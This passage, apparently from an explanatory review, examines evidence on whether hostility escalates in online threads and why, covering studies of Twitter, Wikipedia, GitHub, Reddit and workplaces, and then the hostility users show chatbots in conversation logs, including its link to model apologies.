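Saveski and colleagues examined about 17 million replies between participants, leaving out direct replies to the original tweet. In the news conversations, 30% of replies to toxic tweets were toxic, compared with 18% of replies to other tweets. In the election conversations, the figures were 27% and 16%. Differences between topics could produce these gaps, as they could with Yue's news comments. But suppose the whole gap in the news conversations is influence, that every thread works the same way, and that people react only to the tweet they are answering. If p is the chance that one tweet is toxic, the chance for the reply to it is:

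next p = 0.18 + 0.12p

This gives the following chances along a chain of replies:

| | After a civil tweet | After a toxic tweet |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | 18.0% | 30.0% |
| Second reply | 20.2% | 21.6% |
| Third reply | 20.4% | 20.6% |
| Fourth reply | 20.5% | 20.5% |

A toxic tweet makes the first reply 12 percentage points more likely to be toxic, the second 1.4 points and the third about 0.2. Each step leaves 12% of the previous effect, because most replies to toxic tweets are civil and some replies to civil tweets are toxic anyway. Whether a thread starts with a toxic or a civil tweet, the chance that a reply is toxic soon settles at 0.18/0.88, or 20.5%, and stays there even if hostility keeps spreading from reply to reply for a thousand replies.

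Real threads on Reddit seem to behave similarly. *Analyzing Toxicity in Deep Conversations* (2024) found that toxicity generally fades within the first two or three levels of replies.

Spread would make a thread steadily worse only if people reacted to the thread's whole history, so that five insults affected them more than one. The CNN.com comments fit this pattern, but a mixture of calm and heated threads could have produced the same figures. Recent flagged comments also mattered more than old ones, which fits a short-lived effect better than a cumulative one.

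In *Is offensive commenting contagious online?* (2017), Kwon and Gruzd studied swearing in YouTube comments on Donald Trump's campaign videos. They separated interpersonal swearing, which is directed at another commenter, from public swearing, which isn't. When a top-level comment contained public swearing, the replies tended to contain interpersonal swearing. Among the replies, swearing tended to follow swearing of the same kind. Commenters may have influenced each other. The statistical models allowed for differences between groups of comments, but swearing wasn't randomly assigned, so a shared provocation could also explain the pattern. Swearing is also a rough measure of hostility, since people swear when they agree too.

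Toxic replies to toxic tweets were also more common between strangers. In the news conversations on Twitter, 30% of replies to toxic tweets were toxic when neither person followed the other, compared with 22% to 24% when at least one did. The share also fell from 31.5% for pairs who followed one account in common to 20.6% for pairs who followed 100. People may hold back in front of mutual acquaintances, as Saveski and colleagues suggest, or people with similar interests may have less to fight about. In either case, a thread can become more hostile because strangers have joined it.

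Saveski and colleagues tested whether information about who had replied to and followed whom helps predict toxicity. They grouped conversations by how many of the first ten replies were toxic, then predicted within each group whether the rest of the conversation would be more toxic than the median. Models given this information, but not what anyone had written, were right 61.6% of the time for news and 59.9% for the elections, compared with 50% for guessing. This modest improvement suggests that two threads that look equally hostile after ten replies can develop differently because different people are in them.

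### Civil conversations that end in an attack

Some conversations do go from polite to abusive. In *Conversations Gone Awry*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) looked for early warning signs on Wikipedia's talk pages, where volunteers discuss how to edit articles. They used a classifier to search about 50 million conversations for ones that began civilly and later turned toxic. They kept only those in which three crowd workers all agreed that the last comment was a personal attack. The attacker also had to be one of the two people who started the conversation.

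Some subjects attract more attacks than others, so Zhang and colleagues paired each conversation that ended in an attack with one from the same talk page that stayed civil, choosing the closest in time when there were several. This left 635 pairs. The conversations that ended in an attack more often opened with a direct question or a sentence beginning with "you", while those that stayed civil more often opened with a greeting, thanks or a hedge such as "I think".

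One pair came from the page about the Dyatlov Pass incident. One editor began, "Why there's no mention of it here?" Another wrote, "I don't think this article should rely on one so-so source." Both editors were complaining about the article, but the first demanded an explanation, while the second left room for disagreement.

These signs are weak. Zhang and colleagues asked volunteers to read the first two comments of both conversations in each of 100 pairs and guess which conversation would end in an attack. The majority answer among three volunteers was right 72% of the time. A model that used politeness, the type of opening and the toxicity score was right 64.9% of the time. With only 100 pairs, the volunteers' true accuracy could plausibly be from 63% to 81%, so they may not have been much better than the model.

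The signs also don't show what causes an attack. A blunt question might annoy the other person, or the person asking it might already be annoyed. When the future attacker started the conversation, the other person's reply also contained more "you" than usual, which might mean they were pushing back. Pairing conversations from the same page reduces differences in topic, but not in temperament. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis gives no insight into causes, but that randomized experiments could.

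This dataset also can't show whether hostility usually builds up gradually. The researchers chose conversations that were civil until the last comment, so any attack would look sudden. Half of the conversations they chose end in attacks, although only about 1% of Wikipedia comments are antisocial.

A similar problem affects *Understanding and Predicting Derailment in Toxic Conversations on GitHub* (2025), a study of 202 toxic threads on a site where programmers share and discuss code. Of these threads, 53% had more than one toxic comment, and the paper takes this as a sign that toxicity often escalates. But a later toxic comment isn't necessarily worse than the first, and the other 47% of threads had only one. Every thread in the sample was toxic, so the figure also can't show how often threads stay civil.

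The same study argues that toxicity comes quickly, but its comparison with median gaps isn't evidence that toxic replies are unusually fast. The first toxic comment appeared within an hour of the previous comment in 105 threads, and in 84 of these, the gap was shorter than the thread's median. Gaps of under an hour are likely to be shorter than the median anyway. Those 84 threads are also 42% of the full sample, and about half of all gaps should be below the median by definition. Nineteen first toxic comments came after more than a week of silence.

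Most studies of toxicity on GitHub have also been small. For *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), Rahman, Imran and Damevski labeled more than 124,000 discussions with a language model and had people check the doubtful cases. Their results confirmed some earlier findings and qualified others. They point out that an earlier study, which found that toxic discussions tend to escalate, covered only 205 discussions, all locked to stop further comments. Only 0.22% of GitHub issues are locked, so these discussions were not typical.

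The studies that find escalation and those that don't mostly measure different things. Zhang and colleagues selected conversations that ended in attacks, Saveski and colleagues compared single replies, and Avalle and colleagues averaged whole threads in the order people posted. Averaging could miss two people getting angrier at each other in one branch while dozens of others chat elsewhere. Differences between platforms probably explain less of the disagreement, because Avalle and colleagues found little change within threads on all eight platforms they studied. There is good evidence that long threads don't usually get steadily worse, but much weaker evidence on whether individual quarrels do.

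### Can anyone see an attack coming?

Attacks are hard to forecast, which suggests that hostility doesn't rise steadily before them, since a steady rise would make them easy to predict. Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, tested 13 models on 19,578 conversations from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Half of the conversations ended with a comment that moderators removed for being rude or hostile. The models read one comment at a time and could predict an attack at any point before the last comment.

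The best model, a version of Google's Gemma 2, correctly predicted the outcome of 71% of the conversations. It raised an alarm in 76% of the conversations that ended in an attack, but also in 34% of those that stayed civil. When it correctly predicted an attack, the alarm came about four comments ahead on average. False alarms would be a bigger problem on a real forum, because most conversations there don't end in attacks. If 5% did, and the model's error rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in ten would be correct.

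Researchers have tried giving models additional text on which to base their predictions. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, had a language model write several possible continuations of a conversation and predicted the outcome that occurred in most of them. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) had a model summarize how a GitHub discussion was developing, then predict from the summary whether it would turn toxic.

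People make a different trade-off. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) turned the Change My View task into a game. Nine volunteers revealed conversations one comment at a time and tried to raise an alarm before any attack. In their second round, they were about as accurate overall as the best model. They raised false alarms in 16% of civil conversations, compared with 36% for the model on the same sample, but they missed 44% of the attacks.

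The volunteers seemed to notice when an argument was about to calm down. The model's estimate of the risk fell with the next comment after 61% of its own alarms, but after only 24% of the volunteers' alarms. The 61% probably overstates how often arguments calmed down. The model raises an alarm when its estimate is high, so the next estimate will often be lower by chance, and the researchers left out cases where the next comment was the attack or the end of the conversation. The volunteers also raised alarms when the model's estimate was lower, so it had less room to fall.

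Still, the idea worked when the researchers built it into the model. Before raising an alarm, their system generated ten possible replies and waited if at least eight would bring the risk back below the threshold. False alarms fell from 34% to 27% of civil conversations with no loss of overall accuracy, but the system caught 68% of attacks instead of 76%. Waiting at random helped less. When the system decided to wait, the real replies that followed often contained phrases such as "I would argue" or discussed what a word meant. When it raised the alarm, they more often contained "people like you".

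## Why does one person's hostility set off another's?

Carla's insult in the bike-lane thread could have led to Ben's through mood carry-over, norm inference or payback. These causes lead to different predictions about his next few comments:

| Cause | To Carla | To Dev, in the same thread | To a stranger on another site, minutes later | To Dev, in the same thread, the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
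| Mood carry-over | Ruder | Ruder | Ruder | No change |
| Norm inference | Ruder | Ruder | No change | Ruder |
| Payback | Ruder | No change | No change | No change |

Ben is ruder to Carla in every row, so rude replies to rude people don't help distinguish the causes. Much of the data consists of such replies, including Yue's news comments and the Twitter conversations that Saveski and colleagues studied. Ben's messages to Dev, who did nothing to him, are more informative.

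The table simplifies how people behave. Someone with a grudge may take it out on a bystander, and someone whose insult gets laughs on one site may try it on another site.

### Mood carry-over

Mood carry-over starts when something unpleasant leaves a person irritable. The event needn't involve anyone's hostility, and could be something like a parking fine. In the next conversation, the person finds more to be annoyed by or makes less effort to hold back, and snaps at someone who had nothing to do with it. The hostility should fade as the irritation does.

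The fading is useful because a bad temper doesn't fade. Suppose a researcher compares people who have just been hostile with similar people who haven't, and measures how much likelier the first group is to be hostile again after t minutes:

extra chance = a + b·e^(−t/T)

Here a is the lasting difference between the two groups, b is the initial effect of mood, and T sets how quickly the mood passes. If a is 1 percentage point, b is 4 points and T is 20 minutes, the extra chance is 4.1 points after five minutes, 1.2 after an hour and 1 the next day. A researcher who reported only the average gap would mistake some of a for the effect of mood. The two can't be separated cleanly in the CNN.com data because users chose when to post again, but an experimenter could make people wait for a random length of time.

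The quiz experiment is still the best test of mood carry-over, because the quiz had nothing to do with the article people then discussed. But the experiment didn't vary the delay between the quiz and the discussion, so it can't show that the effect fades. And because a quiz upset people, rather than an insult, it shows only that a bad mood can make someone hostile. It doesn't show that an insult in one conversation can put someone in a bad mood that makes them hostile in another, which is how hostility would spread through mood.

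There is little evidence on why one person's hostility sets off another's. On CNN.com, taking part in a thread with someone else's flagged comment made little difference to how users behaved elsewhere. A workplace study described in PsyPost's *How incivility spreads in the workplace* found that employees who received uncivil remarks became mentally fatigued and were then uncivil to other colleagues. The researchers attribute the fatigue to the ambiguity of curt remarks, because working out whether the speaker meant harm is tiring.

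The rudeness in that study reached people who hadn't caused it, as mood carry-over predicts. But tiredness isn't the same as anger, and all of this happened in workplaces, where employees who hear curt remarks may also conclude that curtness is normal. The social-exclusion experiment in *Troll story* found no effect of mood.

### Norm inference

People mostly want to avoid rejection and punishment, but they rarely know exactly what a group allows. So they look at how others behave and what happens to those who misbehave. Psychologists call the usual behaviour in a group the descriptive norm and the behaviour its members approve of the injunctive norm. When nobody objects to an insult, people take it as evidence that insults are both common and acceptable in the group.

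Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter (2018) ran the most direct experiment on this, reported in *Normative change and culture of hate*. They built an online forum and paid 180 people living in Germany three euros each to comment on nine pictures about feminism, LGBT rights, refugees and multiculturalism, or poverty. Each picture already had comments under it, which the researchers had collected from earlier participants and sorted into friendly, neutral and hostile.

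One group saw two comments of each kind. The researchers removed the hostile comments for a second group and left only friendly ones for a third. A fourth group saw hostile comments with replies that objected to them, such as "this is a prejudiced judgment". Participants didn't learn that comments had been removed and never saw what the others wrote. Three raters scored each comment's hostility toward the people in the picture from 1 to 9, without knowing which group the comment came from. The table counts a comment as hostile if its average score was at least 7.

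| Comments shown | Change in average score | Hostile comments written | People who wrote one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly, neutral and hostile | (comparison group) | 24 of 375 | 11 of 47 |
| Friendly and neutral | −0.39 | 4 of 377 | 3 of 46 |
| Friendly only | −0.40 | 15 of 344 | 8 of 42 |
| Hostile ones answered by objections | −0.14 | 18 of 373 | 11 of 45 |

Removing the hostile comments lowered the average score by about a third of a standard deviation and cut the odds that a comment contained clear hate speech, such as slurs or threats, by 63%, though the true cut could plausibly be anything from 16% to 84%. Unexpectedly, the group that saw only friendly comments wrote more hostile ones than the group that also saw neutral ones, but one person wrote seven of the fifteen.

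Retaliation can't explain these results, because the hostile comments attacked refugees or gay people and the raters scored hostility toward those same groups. A participant who hit back at the commenters would not have raised the score. Mood is harder to rule out, because reading that refugees are "social parasites" may anger people or persuade some of them, as well as show them what the forum tolerates, and deleting the comment removes all of these influences at once.

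Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter's evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that people follow the descriptive norm rather than the injunctive one. They base it on the finding that objections to the hostile comments had no significant effect. But with a standard error of 0.16, the true effect of the objections could be anywhere from a fall of 0.45 points to a rise of 0.17, and that range includes the effect of deletion. The group that saw objections also saw fewer friendly and neutral comments, so the objections weren't the only difference.

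Seeing others object to hate speech seems to change what people think is acceptable, though it doesn't necessarily make them less hostile. In a set of experiments summarized in *Sanctioning hate*, participants who saw such objections objected more often themselves and judged hate speech less appropriate.

#### Stating the rules

A researcher can separate the effect of norms from that of mood by telling people the rules without changing the comments they read. Matias (2019), in *Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation Through Social Norms*, did this in a Reddit science community with 13 million subscribers. He randomly chose which of 2,190 discussions displayed an announcement of the community's rules. According to a review, *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions*, discussions with the announcement were 70% more likely to get comments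 from newcomers and 8% more likely to have comments that followed the rules.

An announcement contains no insult that could have angered people or made them want revenge. But the review describes such reminders as also mentioning who enforces the rules, so people may obey because they expect a moderator to delete comments that break them, whatever they think other members approve of. The rise in newcomers also makes the smaller figure harder to interpret. If the announcement attracted politer people, the comments would improve even if nobody behaved differently. Random assignment doesn't rule this out, because it makes the discussions comparable at the start but not the people who then choose to comment.

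*Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) reports a larger experiment, in which 4,081 people saw a simulated social media feed after a message that emphasized one of seven things, including what most people do and what most people approve of. None of the messages significantly changed how much participants engaged with harmful posts, although the one about what most people do increased engagement with relatively harmless posts. Engaging with a post isn't the same as writing a hostile comment, and a general message shown beforehand is weaker evidence of a place's norms than the behaviour of the people there. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that telling people about a norm has much effect.

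#### Moving between communities

If people are following local norms, the same person should behave differently in different places. *From Toxicity to Conformity* (2025), a study of communities on the messaging app Telegram, describes two earlier studies of Reddit that found this. Users of political forums quickly adapted to each forum's level of toxicity and didn't carry their behaviour from one forum to another. After Reddit banned several hate forums, members who joined other forums didn't use similar hate speech there.

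If a bad mood or a bad character had made these people hostile, they would have been similarly hostile in other forums. Selection and moderation may explain part of the pattern, because the angriest members of a banned forum could have left Reddit, and moderators elsewhere delete hate speech. But neither explains very well why the same person would be ruder in one political forum than in another during the same period.

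It also seems to matter whose hostility a person sees. Ben might learn how to behave from people on his own side, whereas payback should make him respond to opponents. *How social media users adopt the toxic behaviors of ingroup and outgroup accounts* (Zoizner and Levy, 2025) analysed about a million tweets from 12,481 Israeli users in 2023, and six million from the accounts they followed. Toxic tweets from a user's own side were the main predictor of the user's own toxicity. The association with toxic tweets from the other side was smaller and less consistent. Rudeness from a user's own side was associated with both more rudeness and more intolerance toward political groups in the user's own tweets.

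This favours norm inference, but less than it first appears to. People choose whom to follow, and users on the same side react to the same news, so selection or shared provocation could also produce the result. An opponent's rude tweet is also usually about someone else, so the reader has no personal reason to retaliate, and a weak response to it isn't strong evidence against payback.

#### Approval and anonymity

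Upvotes give commenters more direct evidence of what others approve of. *Social Norms and the Dynamics of Online Incivility* (Shmargad, Coe and colleagues, 2021) examined more than 6,000 comments on newspaper articles and found that people who had been uncivil were more likely to be uncivil again if their first uncivil comment had received upvotes or if nearby comments were uncivil. Repeated incivility also earned more upvotes when the comments around it were uncivil, and fewer when they weren't.

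On Gab, a social network unusually welcoming to hate speech, approval seemed to reduce hostility rather than increase it. In *How social responses to online hate messages affect hatefulness*, Yang, Lange and colleagues (2025) started with a thousand hateful posts and tracked more than 1.2 million later posts by the people who wrote them. Those people's posts were less toxic in the short term after they received likes and supportive replies.

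These results may conflict less than they seem to. Yang and colleagues started from hateful posts, and what someone writes after an unusually hateful post tends to be milder. Likes and supportive replies were also common on Gab, while dislikes and critical replies were rare, so a user learned little from one more like. Neither study assigned approval at random, and comments that get many upvotes differ in other ways from those that get none.

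Anonymity alone doesn't explain hostile comments, though people often blame it. *Verbal Venting in the Social Web* (Rösner and Krämer, 2016) points out that there is plenty of aggression on social networks where users are less anonymous. Anonymity may instead make people more responsive to a bad example. In the experiments in *Online Aggression* (Zimmerman, 2012), participants failed at a team word-unscrambling game, then wrote blog posts about it. Anonymous participants were more aggressive than named ones, and they responded more aggressively when they had seen others being aggressive.

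### Payback

In payback, the target of an attack wants to get even with the attacker, so the hostility should end when the attacker leaves. Culpeper and Tantucci (2021), in *The principle of (im)politeness reciprocity*, compare this to bookkeeping. A polite request earns its speaker a credit, which the listener can balance by agreeing politely. An insult creates a debit, which a counter-insult can balance. People feel pressure to match the politeness or rudeness they perceive in others, and Culpeper and Tantucci argue that this pressure is mainly moral.

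The principle allows for exceptions. Someone may decline to return an insult to show that they are above it, but this only works if everyone expected them to return it. Powerful people can also get away with not matching the other person's politeness. In school classrooms, for example, Culpeper and Tantucci found that exchanges tended to shift from polite to less polite.

Repaying hostility in kind doesn't by itself make a quarrel worse. Suppose each reply is k times as hostile as the message it answers. If k is exactly 1, the two people can trade equal insults forever. If k is 1.1, the tenth reply is 2.6 times as hostile as the original insult, and if k is 0.9, it is about a third as hostile. A small error in judging the other person's tone is enough to determine whether the quarrel escalates or dies down.

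Such errors are likely where rudeness is ambiguous. In *Tit for tat?*, Andersson and Pearson (1999) introduced the idea of workplace incivility, which they defined as "low-intensity deviant behavior with ambiguous intent to harm the target" that breaks a workplace's norms of respect. According to *Experienced Incivility in the Workplace*, a meta-analysis, more than 70% of employees have experienced it. Andersson and Pearson proposed that incivility can spiral from a starting point, where people begin trading slights, to a tipping point, where the slights turn into open aggression. If the recipient of a terse email takes it as a deliberate snub and snubs the sender in return, each side can believe it is only matching the other even though k is above 1.

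*Tit for tat?* was a theoretical article, but later findings support part of it. ScienceForWork's research summary, *Death-spiraling within organizations*, reports that employees tend to return bad behaviour at the level they received it, and are almost as likely to escalate. Many theories instead explain bad behaviour at work by the traits and attitudes of the person who behaves badly, as Whitson et al. (2019) point out. But two difficult people in one office would also slight each other repeatedly, so a correlation between the bad behaviour employees receive and their own can't show how much of it is retaliation.

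#### Insults in car parks and online

Culpeper and Tantucci had tested their principle mostly on requests, where matching was by far the most common pattern. There was little evidence that it applied to insults until Culpeper, Tantucci and Field (2025), in *Impoliteness reciprocity online*, compared closely matched sets of online and face-to-face exchanges. The amount of rudeness differed little between the two settings, and in both, people matched the rudeness they received. The settings differed in how quarrels escalated, what third parties did, and how people used sarcasm.

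The face-to-face exchanges were arguments over parking, filmed and uploaded to YouTube. *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, which later used the same arguments to test a chatbot, explains how the researchers scored each turn. They gave two points for each conventional form of insult or threat, one for each insulting or negative word and one for addressing the target as "you", then adjusted for length. "Idiot" by itself gets three points before the adjustment. Scores tended to rise over the course of an argument, while each turn stayed close to the level of the turn it answered, which is roughly what a k slightly above 1 would produce.

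People attacked by several others tended to retaliate less. In one of the videos, a woman driving the wrong way through a British car park swears at a man filming her, a turn that scores 2.5. A passer-by tells her that her mouth is disgusting and that children can hear her, which scores 9.5, and the man refuses to stop filming. The driver answers only, "Listen, I asked her to move." When the others keep attacking her, she goes back to retaliating.

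Neither payback nor norm inference, in its simplest form, predicts this. Three attackers give the driver more to retaliate for than one does, and they are better evidence that hostility is normal here. She may have been afraid, or may have realized that the bystanders disapproved of her in particular. An injunctive norm could explain their disapproval, since a crowd that turns on someone for swearing is enforcing a rule against it, even if it does so rudely.

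These videos are a poor guide to how often quarrels escalate, because the people who uploaded them had labeled them "rude" or "nasty" and would have had little reason to post an argument that died down. The matching also occurred between people who were attacking each other, a situation in which mood and norms predict rudeness too.

#### Whom do witnesses punish?

Witnesses are a better test, because a witness can be rude to the attacker, to the victim or to neither. Reich and Hershcovis (2014), in *Observing Workplace Incivility*, ran two studies of people who saw one person treat another uncivilly. In the second, 48 participants worked on a task alongside hired actors. Witnesses tended to punish the rude person but generally treated the victim no differently. Their negative feelings toward the rude person accounted for the punishment.

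The witnesses were retaliating against the rude person on the victim's behalf. If they had concluded that rudeness was acceptable in that room, or had been put in a bad mood, they should have been ruder to the victim too. However, they may have felt sorry for the victim, which could have cancelled out a general increase in rudeness. With 48 people, the second study could also have missed a small effect.

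### Rudeness passed to a third person

Hostility can also reach people who have given no offence. *Catching rudeness is like catching a cold* (Foulk, Woolum and Erez, 2015) reports three studies of how rudeness spreads. In the first, a single rude episode was enough to make someone pass rudeness on to the people they dealt with next, and this could happen to anybody. For example, if Carla is rude to Ben, Ben may then be rude to Dev, who had no part in the first exchange.

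The other two studies looked for the mechanism in a laboratory. Foulk and colleagues proposed that seeing rudeness brings related ideas to mind more easily, so people are more likely to read an ambiguous next message as hostile and respond accordingly. In one test, according to the British Psychological Society, participants who had watched a rude encounter responded with spite, as if dealing with a hostile customer.

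Scientific American's *Rude Behavior Spreads Like a Disease* argues that rudeness probably spreads unintentionally. Employees may copy a boss on purpose, but they also catch rudeness from customers, whom they have little reason to imitate. This counts against some versions of norm inference, though people can pick up a norm without noticing it.

This route may feel like payback to the person involved. Ben would sincerely say that Dev was rude to him, but an outside reader would find nothing rude in Dev's message. Researchers can therefore tell this route from actual payback by having other people rate the message that Ben answered.

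It should also be possible to distinguish this route from a bad mood. If seeing rudeness changes how people interpret messages, it should matter most when a message is ambiguous and hardly at all when it is plainly friendly, whereas a bad mood may make people short with friendly people too.

Foulk and colleagues found that rudeness spread to people who weren't involved, whereas Reich and Hershcovis found that witnesses directed it at the person who had been rude. Both can happen. Witnesses who can punish the rude person may do so, and then have no quarrel with anyone else. If the rude person has left and a curt stranger speaks next, witnesses may blame the stranger.

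### Findings that fit several causes

Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter's *Effect of External Shocks on Norms on Online Hate Speech* (2018) compares online forum comments written before and after Islamist terrorist attacks in the German towns of Würzburg and Ansbach in the summer of 2016. It reports that hateful comments increased after the attacks, not only about immigrants and Muslims but also about LGBT people and women's rights. Payback can't explain the second increase, because nobody thought those groups were responsible for the attacks.

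The two researchers treat the change as a breakdown of the norm against hate speech. People who see more hate toward Muslims may well conclude that the forum tolerates hate in general. But frightened and angry people may also lash out at groups that had nothing to do with the attacks. Mood should pass within hours or days, while a changed norm could last as long as the hateful comments remained visible. A single before-and-after comparison therefore can't distinguish the two explanations.

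Zimmerman's experiment also mixes the effects of frustration and aggressive examples. Everyone had failed the game, so the examples may have worked mainly on people who were already frustrated. The quiz experiment avoided this problem by varying the two separately.

In the browser-extension experiment, hiding toxic posts made people's own posts less toxic, which any of the three causes could explain. Someone who never sees an insult can't retaliate against it, learn the site's norms from it or be upset by it. Toxicity scores alone don't show whether retaliation or norms mattered more, but a record of who each hostile comment was aimed at would help. If retaliation was the main cause, most of the drop should be in attacks on people who had attacked the user first. If norms were the main cause, attacks on everyone else should have fallen as well.

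Retaliation also doesn't explain what Kwon and Gruzd found in comments on Donald Trump's campaign videos, where public swearing tended to draw replies that swore at another commenter. No commenter had insulted the people replying, so they had nothing to retaliate for. They may have taken the swearing as permission to swear, been irritated by it, or already been angry about Trump.

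## Do people grow more hostile to a chatbot as they talk to it?

People seem to get somewhat ruder to chatbots in long conversations, though very few become hostile. Nobody has shown that the chatbot's replies cause the change. The best evidence comes from the logs that Zeng and colleagues studied. These are easier to interpret than comment threads in one respect, because each conversation has a single user. A rise in hostility therefore can't come from rude people joining or mild people leaving.

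The logs contain 777,453 English conversations with 25 models from April to August 2023. They come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people try out and compare models, and from a related demo site. Many visitors were testing what they could get a model to write, so abuse was probably more common there than in everyday use.

### How often do people abuse chatbots?

The two detectors described earlier, the word list for abuse of the assistant and OpenAI's moderation classifier, rarely marked the same message. Zeng and colleagues had a language model judge samples of the marked messages, then scaled down the counts to match:

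| Marked by | Messages | Share that mistreated the assistant | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,300 |
| Moderation classifier only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,100 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,100 |

Together these give the estimate mentioned earlier, that 0.90% of the 1.5 million user messages contain mistreatment. But mistreatment is broader than hostility, and most of the estimated cases are jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules, or pressure to write sexual content. After the same kind of correction, the word list's categories for swearing, insults, threats and identity hate cover only about 0.13% of messages. Both detectors also miss some mistreatment. One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither had marked and found it in four, though these were sexual or roleplay prompts rather than insults.

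In newer logs, users often run into problems that might annoy them. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from April and May 2026. In 49.7% of them, something got in the user's way, such as a misunderstanding or a mistake by the model. These problems often led to something useful, such as a clearer request, so they didn't necessarily make users angry. In 72.9% of the conversations with a problem, users tried to fix it, mostly by correcting the model, supplying what was missing or rewording the request.

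Some users may have been rude while they did so. Shao and colleagues only had totals for groups of conversations, so they couldn't follow anyone's tone from message to message. Anthropic had also removed conversations that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5% of the total, and some of those may have been abusive.

*SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 publicly shared conversations from five chatbot platforms. A moderation classifier marked 2.9% of user messages as toxic, ranging from 1.3% on Perplexity to 4.0% on Grok. On every platform, conversations with more toxic user messages also had more toxic replies. The paper concludes that toxic users elicit toxic replies, but the correlation doesn't show who influenced whom. It could also arise without any hostility between user and model, because someone who asks for an obscene story and gets one will raise the toxicity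 scores of both.

### Do some models provoke more abuse than others?

In the 2023 logs, the moderation classifier marked harassment in 0.54% of conversations with Claude 1 and 7.21% of those with FastChat-T5, a small early model. One possible explanation is that bad models make people angry.

If that were the main reason, harassment rates should be similar across models in users' first messages, which come before any reply, and differ more afterwards. Zeng and colleagues found the reverse. Among the 24 models with at least 2,000 conversations, the share of messages marked as harassment ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% for first messages, but only from 0.34% to 2.26% for messages that followed a reply. The standard deviation across models was 1.14 times the average for first messages and 0.44 times the average for later ones.

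Copied prompts exaggerate the differences between models in how often first messages are abusive. Only 291,112 of 775,572 first messages were distinct, and a few people repeatedly pasting the same prompt into one model could make that model look heavily abused. When the researchers counted each text once, the highest rate was still 15 times the lowest, and the standard deviation was 0.88 times the average.

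So the differences between models come mostly from who uses them and what those people want. Some users look for a model with few restrictions and start by asking for something offensive. Others may adjust their first message to the model they have been given. The logs don't show which of these happened, because they don't record whether the user chose the model or the site assigned an anonymous one.

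This result is more about toxic requests than abuse, because the moderation classifier mostly flags requests. A model's behaviour may still matter, since rates after a reply differed almost sevenfold between models. Some of that difference is probably also due to selection, because a person who plans to abuse a chatbot may start with "hello".

### Does hostility rise during a conversation?

Both detectors marked fewer second messages than first ones, and then the rates climbed. The pattern depends on the kind of message:

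| Marked by the word list | First message | Second | Twelfth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, demands and false claims of authority | 1.14% | 0.53% | 0.74% |
| Swearing, insults and threats | 0.84% | about 0.77% | 1.25% |
| Swearing, insults and threats, in conversations with at least 12 user messages | not reported | 0.53% | 1.25% |

Jailbreak attempts mostly come at the start of a conversation. People often paste in a prepared text, and the word list's 6,403 jailbreak matches contained only 2,199 different texts. Swearing, insults and threats become more common later, as one would expect if users get frustrated.

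The last row follows the same conversations throughout, so milder conversations ending sooner can't explain the rise from 0.53% to 1.25%. Conversations that went on to reach 12 messages were milder than average at the second message, whereas long comment threads tend to be more hostile from the start.

Following a fixed group creates a different problem. People who insult a chatbot may then leave, and the group excludes those who did so at the second message but includes those who did so at the twelfth. Suppose 20% of users leave after an ordinary message and 66% leave after a hostile one. A constant hostility rate of 1.25% would then appear as about 0.53% at every message before the twelfth. These departures can't fully explain the result, because they would produce a flat line with a jump at the end, and Zeng and colleagues describe a climb.

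More seriously, the rising line may not measure hostility to the chatbot. Across the logs, nearly nine-tenths of the matches in the swearing, insults and threats group were swear words, and only 11.5% of the swear words in the sample the researchers checked were directed at the assistant. The word list also matches fiction and roleplay, so the line will rise if stories get cruder as they go on, even if nobody is annoyed with the model. The researchers didn't check whether the word list was equally accurate early and late in a conversation. If it was, real abuse of this kind rose from about one message in 1,300 to one in 570.

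According to *Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026), Lazebnik and colleagues found that people become less polite to AI during an interaction, and that this happens faster than it does between people. But someone who stops typing "please" isn't being hostile, and may just have realized that the chatbot works as well without it.

### Do apologies make users angrier?

When a chatbot apologizes, the user's next message is more likely to be hostile. Zeng and colleagues examined 721,020 pairs of model replies and the user messages that followed, and searched the replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "my apologies". The word list marked 3.16% of user messages as hostile after an apology and 1.66% after other replies, an odds ratio of 1.94.

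Refusals account for part of this gap. Many apologies come with a refusal, as in "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and refusals are also followed by more hostility. After adjusting for refusals, hedging, the reply's length and position, and the conversation's length, the odds ratio was 1.56.

Users who have just been hostile are also more likely to be hostile again. The odds that the word list marked a message were about 27 times as high if it had marked the user's previous one. Allowing for this as well reduced the apology ratio to 1.25 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.34). At the rate of 1.66%, that means about four extra hostile messages per thousand apologies instead of 15. When the researchers used the moderation classifier instead of the word list, the same adjustment reduced the ratio from 2.19 to 1.64.

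The word list itself could have produced some of the association. It counts "stop apologizing" as hostile, and people rarely write that to a model that hasn't apologized. When the researchers used only the categories that had proved more accurate, which leave out that phrase, the ratio was 1.69 before allowing for earlier hostility, so the phrase can't explain the whole result.

In this check, however, the users may mainly have been trying again to get something the model wouldn't write, rather than insulting it. Across the logs, about nine-tenths of the matches in those more accurate categories were jailbreaks or requests for sexual content, and the moderation classifier also mostly marks requests. The association remained, with a ratio of 1.62, when the researchers left out replies in which their software detected a refusal. But the software searched for ten patterns of wording and probably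 missed some refusals.

#### Why the result reverses across models

Comparing whole models gives the opposite result. Across 24 models, those that apologized more often received less hostility after their replies (correlation −0.47).

An invented example shows how both results can be true. One model apologizes in 10% of its replies, and its users are hostile after 1.5% of its apologies and 1% of its other replies. Another apologizes in 2% of its replies, and its users are hostile after 4.5% of its apologies and 3% of its other replies. Hostility is more common after an apology with both models, but the model that apologizes more has an overall hostility rate of about 1%, compared with about 3% for the other.

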